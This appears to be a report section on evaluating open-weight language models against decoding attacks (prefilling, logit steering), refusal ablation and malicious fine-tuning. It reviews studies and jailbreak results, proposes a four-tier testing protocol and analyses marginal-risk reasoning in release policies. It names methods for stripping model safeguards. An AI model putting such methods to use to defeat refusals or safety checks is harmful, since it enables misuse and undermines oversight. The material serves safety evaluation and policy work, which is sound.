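The marginal risk of decoding attacks depends on whether a model is open to them and whether it is open to tampering. In the table, a model counts as closed to tampering only if misusers cannot fine-tune it, ablate its refusals, or download a copy that someone else has modified. A model with SEAM that resisted fine-tuning would still count as open to tampering, and so be in the top row, if ablation worked on it. Removing hazardous knowledge lowers the possible harm in all four cells.

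| | Open to decoding attacks | Closed to decoding attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to tampering** | Usually close to zero, because most misusers have an alternative that is at least as good. Higher for a new model without a modified copy, or for people who can't tamper with it themselves. Most current open-weight models are here. | Zero, but misusers can tamper with the model instead, so the defence prevents little harm. |
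| **Closed to tampering** | Potentially high. Decoding may give access to almost all the harm the model could do, apart from what people can already get with prompts. Neither TAR nor SEAM has clearly put a model here. | Zero. Any remaining harm comes from prompts that get past the refusals. |

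## What do decoding attacks tell an evaluator about a model's worst case?

A worst-case evaluation measures what a model can do after the strongest changes a capable misuser could make. No published model has clearly withstood tampering but failed against decoding attacks. The next model might, and only testing would show it, so decoding attacks can be useful to evaluators even where misusers have better options.

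### Value to a misuser and value to a tester

A misuser needs only one method that works, so someone who already has a good modified model gains nothing from a decoding attack that produces the same answers. But an evaluator must assess a particular model, often before its release, without knowing which method will work best on it. Trying several is therefore worthwhile, even if most turn out to be redundant.

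A decoding attack can be informative even if it reveals nothing that fine-tuning wouldn't. It may give the same result with less work, or it may show why a model's refusals fail. Qi and colleagues prefilled a few words of Llama 2's answers and found that its refusals were shallow, which a fine-tuning test alone would not have shown.

A misuser whose attack fails tries another, but an evaluator whose attack fails has to decide whether the model is robust or the attack was weak. An evaluator who wrongly concludes that the model is robust can lead a developer to publish weights that it can't recall.

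### Why every attack gives a lower bound

An attack that gets a harmful answer proves that the model can give one. An attack that fails proves very little, because a different attack might have worked. Let $s_a(m)$ be the harmfulness score that attack $a$ reaches on model $m$, let $T$ be the attacks that the evaluator tried, and let $A$ be every attack that anyone could try. Then

$$\max_{a \in T} s_a(m) \le \max_{a \in A} s_a(m)$$

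The right-hand side is the model's true worst case, but the evaluator measures only the left-hand side. An evaluator can't try every possible prompt, let alone every possible attack. There are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

The best available estimate of a model's worst case is the maximum over the attacks tried, not their average. Adding a weak attack lowers the average without making the model safer, but it can't lower the maximum.

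The following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Prefilling | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Refusal ablation | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| **Maximum of all four** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **Maximum without prefilling** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

All three models are about equally dangerous, but a different attack is strongest on each. Leaving out prefilling doesn't change the results for models A and B, but it makes model C look less than half as dangerous as it is.

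Real models show parts of this pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembles model A. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro almost always refused direct requests, but in some tests it gave harmful help with nearly all of them when attackers reused one short opening (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). Neither result shows how the model would respond to tampering. The closest match to model C is the small Qwen model with the SEAM safeguard, on which Kuo and colleagues had more success with prefilling than with refusal ablation.

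An evaluator can also score each request by the attack that works best on it. If one attack works on 60 of 100 requests and another works on 30 of the other 40, the better attack scores 60%, but someone misusing the model who tries both gets answers to 90 requests.

Taking a maximum favours lucky results. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tries each on 100 requests. Chance will typically move each measured rate by about five percentage points, and if these errors are independent, the highest of the ten will average about 58%. The evaluator can correct for this by repeating the highest-scoring attack on new requests. The lower bound is valid only if the successes it counts are real.

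### How well tampering predicts other attacks

Che and colleagues tested whether evaluators can use attacks on a model's weights and activations to anticipate the threat from prompts that nobody has thought of yet. They borrowed the idea from engineering, where a building has to withstand much larger loads than its designers expect.

They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge useful for biological weapons. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one public model, for a total of 65 models, then tested each against 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which altered the model's internal signals, deleted some of its weights or trained it further.

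The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biosecurity test, on which guessing would score 25%, for the best version from each of four methods.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

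Tampering recovered nearly all of the knowledge in the representation rerouting model, although testing with prompts alone would have suggested that it was almost gone. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the model lost most of its usefulness. In this test it scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original.

The fine-tuning attacks were also quick. None used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

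Che and colleagues then looked for patterns across attacks. Each model has 11 results, one per attack, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 11 dimensions. If the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses, the points would spread out in every direction. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, showed that they did not. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, in order of size, then

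$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{11}} = 0.89$$

Three numbers per model capture 89% of the variation in the original 11 numbers. Che and colleagues call this a "low-dimensional robustness subspace". It suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses, so an evaluator can learn most of what a long list of attacks would show by running a few dissimilar ones. But the remaining 11% of the variation could include the effect of the one attack that matters for a particular model. The 65 models are also less varied than their number suggests, since 64 came from eight training runs on the same original model.

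On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. AISI then contributed a private attack that the researchers outside AISI could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Some milder forms of tampering, such as deleting weights or training on harmless text, were better at predicting which models would be vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between forecast and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

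A fine-tuning test gives only a lower bound on what better fine-tuning could achieve. Tse and colleagues' description of tampering tests as giving tighter upper bounds on what people could extract from the weights is therefore too strong if taken literally. A fine-tuning test usually overestimates what prompts can achieve, so it is a cautious guide to them, but AISI's attack outperformed fine-tuning on five models.

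Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals, using nine published versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the success of tampering and prompt attacks.

None of the 11 attacks was a decoding attack, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning predicts success at prefilling or logit steering. Che and colleagues required every attack to work across many questions, so that they would not credit the model with an answer that the attack had supplied. Evaluators who test decoding attacks could take a similar precaution, because a prefilled opening can contain part of the answer, and a helper model used for steering may supply information that the target lacks. They can check for this by using neutral openings and testing the helper alone.

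### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The fine-tuning attacks in that study were meant only to recover knowledge already in a model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also tried to make it more skilled. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

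The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% while maintaining its score on graduate-level science questions. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

For biology, they taught the model to search the web as it reasoned and trained it on specialist questions, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. They compared the trained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, and with three open-weight models.

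| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better, as was gpt-oss before this training |

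In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web access.

For hacking, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, which the extra training did little to fix.

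Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. Their comparison probably overstates the increase, because they did not fine-tune the rival models. But they may have underestimated the worst case, since their training data were limited, their tools were simple and they did not try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release, though SecureBio's tests were a partial check. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little to the last.

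### What this measures that decoding cannot

Prefilling and changes to sampling can show what the released model is able to write, but not what it could learn with further training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. On the long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A good prefill might have revealed much of that ability without any training, but it could not have taught the model to search the web more effectively.

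The hacking results were different because gpt-oss never refused those tasks, so an attack on its refusals had nothing to remove. Repeated sampling could still help, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for someone searching downloaded software for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

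The expensive training therefore revealed little about hacking that simpler tests would have missed, though OpenAI had to run the training to find that out. The result may not carry over to other models, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools, which left less for an adversary to add.

### Who publishes such tests

Few developers have followed OpenAI in reporting tampering tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different developer, released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a tampering test. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. These figures cover only what developers disclosed, and some may have run tests without publishing them. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests,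 developers may miss dangerous abilities or adopt superficial safeguards that only look good in the tests they choose.

Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the fine-tuning service Tinker, has also since reported a test of this kind, on its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling, whose weights it released in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes a fine-tuning study to elicit the model's worst-case capabilities, along with tests by four outside organisations. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), the company used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, and concluded that Inkling offered misusers no material advantage over existing open-weight models. The card gives a benchmark score for the released model's handling of harmful requests, but only this general conclusion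 about the versions with suppressed refusals.

Chinese developers have disclosed other kinds of evidence. Constantin reports that Moonshot AI published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and for a version trained without its restrictions. That comparison shows how much skill the restrictions removed, but not how much of it an outsider could restore by fine-tuning. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. In a November 2026 framework co-written with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, but they don't say whether the partners tried fine-tuning GLM-5.3.

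Developers mostly test safety in private, against their own standards, and have no obligation to release the results, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The article recommends testing resistance to refusal ablation before any open release.

### Decoding as a quick screen

Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap, but they can't thoroughly fine-tune every open-weight model because there are far too many. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, partly because tampering attacks require so much computing. Decoding attacks could serve as a first screen because they need no training data or training software and run on any machine that can run the model.

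How much a screen saves depends on how thorough it is. At the earlier price of about a fifth of a cent per answer, trying one opening on each of FAR.AI's 179 harmful requests would cost about 40 cents per model. Trying all 115 of FAR.AI's openings on each request would cost about $45. The search over 40 fine-tuning runs priced earlier would cost about $165 per model. For a thousand models, the totals are roughly $400, $45,000 and $165,000, excluding the cost of judging the answers. These comparisons are rough because large models cost more to run and train.

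Instead of a decoding screen or a 40-run search, an evaluator can do a single short fine-tuning run, which may cost only a few dollars. Che and colleagues needed no more than 16 training steps to undo unlearning, and their tampering attacks took less computation than the leading prompt-search methods. For small models, the main advantage of decoding is therefore convenience. Decoding matters more for very large or unusual models, which an evaluator may be able to run but not train.

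Decoding attacks also test the weights as the developer released them. If a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer, the evaluator has to ask whether the knowledge was already there or came from the training examples. If the released model gives one after a neutral prefill, the knowledge can only have come from that model. Decoding attacks are fast as well. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine published their results on Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after Moonshot AI announced the model.

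The greatest danger is that an evaluator will be falsely reassured when a screen finds nothing. Even the unprotected Llama 3.1 8B would have looked fairly safe when tested with Kuo and colleagues' generic opening, although refusal ablation removed most of its refusals.

A failed screen says little because most models are vulnerable to something. Suppose that 90% of new models have refusals that some attack can defeat, and that a quick screen detects 70% of those models and never raises a false alarm. These figures are invented. If a model passes, the probability that it is vulnerable anyway is

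$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1} \approx 0.73$$

Passing the screen has lowered the probability only from 90% to 73%.

A successful screen can also lead an evaluator to underestimate the danger. Openings that made gpt-oss-120b skip its reasoning got past its refusals but sharply lowered its maths scores. An evaluator who measured dangerous skills with such an opening might wrongly conclude that the model lacked them, unless they also ran a test on harmless questions, like FAR.AI's, and found the loss.

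The judge can also introduce error. If it counts confident nonsense as harmful help, the supposed lower bound will be too high. If evaluators use one judge for decoding attacks and another for fine-tuning, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the attacks or the judges.

### A protocol in four tiers

According to Casper and colleagues, no existing test suite covers the full range of tampering. Tse and colleagues list some of what a complete suite would need to cover, including fine-tuning, steering, editing, pruning and merging models. An evaluator can make the task manageable by working through four tiers, each requiring deeper changes to the model than the last. The table matches the tiers with Tse and colleagues' categories of misuser.

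| Tier | What the evaluator tries | Who could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Direct requests, known jailbreaks and automated searches for new ones | Ordinary users, at least for known jailbreaks |
| Decoding | Repeated sampling, several kinds of prefill, and logit steering if a suitable helper exists | Ordinary users with ready-made tools; otherwise skilled developers |
| Activations | Refusal ablation and other changes to the model's internal signals | Skilled developers |
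| Weights | Fine-tuning to remove refusals, then training in dangerous skills | Skilled developers can remove refusals; adding skills may take a professional or well-resourced team |

The evaluator should use the same requests and the same judge in every tier, and report the most harmful result from each tier along with the overall maximum. Separate results show how much effort the harm requires. Almost anyone can misuse a model that fails in the first tier, but if it fails only after expensive specialist training, the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups, unless one of them publishes its fine-tuned model.

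If known jailbreaks already get answers to nearly every request, as they did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evaluator doesn't need more attacks to show that the refusals fail. But training may make even a model that never refuses more dangerous by improving its skills, so the evaluator should still take a highly capable model to the last tier. The evaluator should also never stop testing just because early attacks fail.

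Some attacks work better together. On one small protected Llama model, Kuo and colleagues had about twice as much success combining refusal ablation with prefilling as using ablation alone. An evaluator should therefore also try decoding attacks on the ablated and fine-tuned versions, which takes little extra effort once those versions exist.

In the last tier, the evaluator needs to choose carefully when to stop training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, so a short test can make a temporary defence look permanent. Training for too long can also ruin the model, so the evaluator should limit how much accuracy it may lose, as TamperBench did.

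Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised tests for those that match them, and simpler checks for those well below. They also recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer changes the training data, the training methods, the tools available to the model or how it releases the model. They cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous capability in larger models, so results from a smaller model in the same family are not a safe substitute.

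## Is zero marginal risk a reason to ignore decoding attacks?

Evaluators have reasons to run decoding attacks even when misusers gain nothing from them, but developers and governments must decide which weaknesses deserve money and attention. If decoding attacks have zero marginal risk because misusers can fine-tune the model instead, defending against decoding attacks alone achieves nothing. That doesn't make them unimportant, because fine-tuning can also have zero marginal risk when misusers can use decoding attacks instead.

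### Two routes to the same harm

Suppose that decoding attacks alone would allow a harm of 10, in invented units, and that fine-tuning alone would also allow 10. The two are perfect substitutes, so having both allows no more harm than having either. If $v$ is the harm possible with a given set of open routes, $D$ is decoding and $F$ is fine-tuning, then

$$v(\varnothing)=0, \qquad v(D)=v(F)=v(D,F)=10$$

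The marginal risk of decoding is $v(D,F)-v(F)=0$, and the marginal risk of fine-tuning is $v(D,F)-v(D)=0$, but closing both routes reduces the harm by 10. An analyst who ignored every route with zero marginal risk would ignore both and leave all the harm in place.

Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, because the other four mines would have caused the disease anyway. Some courts would still hold every company liable, even though at least four of the five would have had to protect the worker to prevent the cancer.

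### Sharing out the responsibility

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids giving everyone a share of zero. It imagines the routes opening one after another, records how much harm each adds when its turn comes, and averages over every possible order. If decoding opens first, it adds 10 and fine-tuning then adds nothing. In the other order, fine-tuning adds 10 and decoding adds nothing. Decoding's share is therefore

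$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 5$$

Fine-tuning's share is also 5, and the two shares add up to the full harm.

This divides responsibility reasonably but is a poor guide to what to fix first. Closing decoding first removes 0 units of harm, even though its share is 5, while closing it after fine-tuning removes 10. If each fix uses resources worth 4 units of harm, a developer who makes only one fix wastes 4 units, while one who makes both removes 10 units for 8, a net gain of 2. If no fix for fine-tuning exists, decoding still has a share of 5, but money spent on closing it achieves nothing.

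The shares also depend on how the analyst counts routes. If downloading a modified model counts as a third route that is enough by itself, decoding's share falls to 3.3, although decoding itself has not changed.

To set priorities, a developer needs to compare whole packages of fixes by cost and by the harm each would remove.

### Who has no other route?

Would-be misusers differ in which attacks they can use, so decoding and its alternatives are substitutes for only some people. There are four groups: those who can use both decoding and another route, those who can use only decoding, those who can use only other routes, and those who can use neither. Let $h_B$ be the harm done by the group that can use both, and $h_D$ the harm done by the group that can use only decoding. If each route either works fully for a person or not at all, decoding's marginal risk is $h_D$ and its Shapley share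 is $h_D + h_B/2$.

The size of the decoding-only group can change quickly. The table compares the same 1,000 hypothetical misusers before and after someone publishes a good modified copy of the model. Each misuser does one unit of harm if any route works for them.

| Routes the person can use | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding and another route | 50 | 300 |
| Decoding only | 270 | 20 |
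| Another route only | 30 | 180 |
| Neither | 650 | 500 |
| **Total harm** | **350** | **500** |

When the copy appears, decoding's marginal risk falls from 270 to 20 because most of the people who depended on decoding gain an alternative. Nothing has become safer, and total harm rises from 350 to 500. Decoding's Shapley share is then 170, which counts the 20 people who still depend on it and half of the 300 who also have an alternative.

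Counting people is only a rough guide to harm. If one of the 20 were a well-funded group that could do 100 units of harm, and the other 19 could do one unit each, decoding's marginal risk would be 119 units.

Nobody appears to have measured the size of this group for any real model. Tse and colleagues sort misusers into tiers but don't estimate how many people are in each. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) finds that developers often leave their assumptions about misusers unstated or inconsistent, and proposes describing misusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes would help an analyst assign misusers to rows of the table, but not estimate how many belong in each. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier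 AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

The evidence on modified copies suggests that the group is small for popular models and larger for a new model in its first days, but it isn't enough to estimate the group's size in either case.

Analysts could also put too many people in the first row. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which one dangerous model can fully replace another, and the same conditions apply to routes into a single model:

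- *Awareness.* The person has to know that the alternative exists. Someone who has read about prefilling may never have heard of modified models.
- *Low switching costs.* Moving to the alternative has to be easy. A person who has already downloaded more than a terabyte of official weights may not want to download a modified version as well.
- *No complementarities.* Using both routes together must bring no extra benefit. Prefilling sometimes makes an ablated model comply more often, so this condition can fail.

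If either route alone allowed a harm of 10 but the two together allowed 14, each would have a marginal risk of 4.

### The case for relying on marginal risk

Marginal risk is still the right measure for someone who can change only one thing. In the invented example, once the modified copy exists, a perfect defence against decoding removes 20 of the 500 units of harm. Filtering the training data would remove 50 if it reduced the harm that every misuser could do by 10%. A developer who looked only at attack success rates might choose the decoding defence, because decoding attacks often succeed.

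Using marginal risk in decisions about releasing a model also avoids blaming the release for harms that were already possible. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, uses it for this reason and to avoid restricting open-weight models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology all urged the agency to consider marginal risk. Meta and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome, but not all the supporters were companies that build models.

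*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, provided that analysts express the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a decoding attack that doubles the number of people misusing a model, from 1 to 2, matters much less than one that increases it by 1%, from 10,000 to 10,100.

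### Rising baselines and small steps

The main objection is that if developers compare each new model with the riskiest one already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that this could make total risk grow exponentially, and they call it a slippery slope for open-weight releases in particular.

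If each release may add a fraction $r$ to the risk that already exists, the total after $n$ releases is

$$R_n = R_0(1+r)^n$$

With $r$ at 5%, twenty releases raise the risk to about 2.7 times its original level, although none of them breaks the rule. If the baseline had been fixed at $R_0$, the second release would have exceeded the same 5% limit.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Quebec AI institute Mila, makes a harsher version of the argument in *marginal risk is bs*. He argues that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the risk rises by about 10%. A company whose next step would add too much risk can also split it into several smaller steps without slowing down overall. Krueger also objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" rarely excuses putting lives at risk. He imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic,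 and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first acceptable.

In that example, however, a proper calculation of marginal risk supports Krueger's conclusion. If the accidents are independent, one laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and the two together have a 21% chance. Each laboratory's marginal risk is almost as large as its total risk, because a leak from one doesn't substitute for a leak from the other. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about accidents caused by AI models. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second one like it exposes more people to such advice.

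Marginal risk is misleading when the harm is overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each be enough. In a reply to Krueger's post, a reader supposes that each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and that the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two. The third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk that almost nobody would accept. Krueger agreed that his estimate, which put one developer's marginal risk at a tenth to a third of the total, was too simple.

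Defenders of using marginal risk to judge models can answer the objection about rising baselines by adding a fixed limit on total risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies or regulators need to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they compare models. Otherwise, small increases could add up to an unacceptable level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. NTIA likewise says that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because other unsafe systems exist.

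European transport regulators apply a stricter comparison. Williams and colleagues explain that under a principle that translates as "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The principle therefore doesn't allow each new system to add a little more danger.

A fixed limit helps only if outsiders can tell whether a company has kept to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that others could verify.

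### One weak safeguard as an excuse for another

Developers can also use marginal risk as an excuse to defend against neither attack. The team working on decoding attacks can say its work is pointless while fine-tuning remains easy, and the fine-tuning team can say the same while decoding attacks remain easy. Each team is right about its own work considered alone, but the model stays vulnerable to both attacks.

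A common reply is that safeguards work in layers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers combine training, filters and monitoring because no layer stops every attack. If three layers each stop 70% of attacks and fail independently, 2.7% of attacks get through.

But that reply doesn't quite fit decoding and fine-tuning, because they are separate routes to the same goal rather than layers an attacker has to get past in turn. If defences against each worked 70% of the time, independently of each other, an attacker who tried both routes would succeed 51% of the time. If fine-tuning had no defence at all, the attacker would always succeed, however good the decoding defence was. This supports working on decoding defences as part of a plan that also covers tampering, but not as a substitute for one.

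A developer might still start researching a decoding defence now, because it could take years to build and they might want it ready when a method of resisting fine-tuning works. In that case, the relevant figure is decoding's marginal risk in the future model, not in today's.

### How release policies use the idea

Developers mostly use marginal risk to compare one model with another. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred to risk relative to competitors' models, directly or by implication. The rules differed considerably:

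- Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
- OpenAI allowed a similar adjustment only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.
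- Google DeepMind said it might relax its protection of a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security had similar capabilities.
- Meta counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.

The substitutes problem applies directly to Meta's test. If two companies released models that could each enable the same attack, the attack could still occur if either model were unavailable, so neither would meet the test. This describes the policies as of October 2025, and companies revise them often. None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote mentions decoding, because they concern differences between models, not between ways of attacking a model.

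Tse and colleagues consider the marginal risk of an open-weight release minimal if the model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they also ask developers to sort models into three zones. A model belongs in the green zone, which allows full release, only if its risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes its refusals. They recommend a staged or restricted release for models in the yellow zone and suspending release for those in the red zone. Because small increases in risk can build up over successive releases, they also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

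This combination handles the substitutes problem reasonably well. A developer can't argue that fine-tuning makes decoding irrelevant, or the reverse, because the zones depend on what the model could do after its safeguards fail. Tse and colleagues don't name decoding attacks. They list "steering" among the changes developers should test. They mention modifications made while a model runs only as a way to remove labels from AI-generated content.

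NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less advanced AI, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition makes sense for legislation, because no law can recall the earlier weights, but it also means the baseline rises as more weights are released. NTIA also acknowledged that most research uses models that are already public, so evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights. The agency's background chapter discusses fine-tuning and jailbreaks as ways past safeguards, but not decoding attacks.

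Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion by looking at absolute risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, because misusers can disable safeguards and nobody can undo a release. Both reasons apply whether misusers choose decoding attacks or fine-tuning.

The EU's rules combine the two approaches. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their legal duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin and proceed only if the resulting risk is acceptable. This standard is largely absolute, but the code exempts a model from its rules on protecting weights from theft if a more capable model is already available for download.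 Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether companies may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures.

The code requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Those examples don't include decoding attacks, but they aren't exhaustive. Signatories also agree that assessments should consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are foreseeable. Altered decoding software and repeated sampling fit that description well.

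### The gap between open and closed models

How much these attacks matter depends on what open-weight models can do. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues said the best ones were less than a year behind the best closed models and that the gap had been shrinking. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year, while AISI found a gap of four to seven months for cyber skills. These figures cover different abilities, so they don't establish a trend.

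A narrower gap increases the potential harm from every route. If a more capable model doubled the harm that each person in the table could do, decoding's marginal risk after the modified copy appears would rise from 20 to 40, and the total harm from 500 to 1,000. Misusers could only partly replace that model with closed models of similar ability, because closed-model providers can filter answers and suspend accounts.

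The risk added by decoding attacks also depends on how far the best open-weight model is ahead of the next best. Before anyone publishes a modified copy of the leading model, people can download a modified copy of the runner-up. In the table, 250 of the 270 people who depend on decoding at that stage can use a modified model. If the runner-up would let them do 80% as much harm, a decoding attack on the leader adds only 0.2 units for each of those 250 people, and its marginal risk is 70 instead of 270. If the runner-up is only 30% as useful, the marginal risk is 195. Decoding attacks therefore add the most risk when a new open-weight model is far ahead of the others and nobody has modified it yet.
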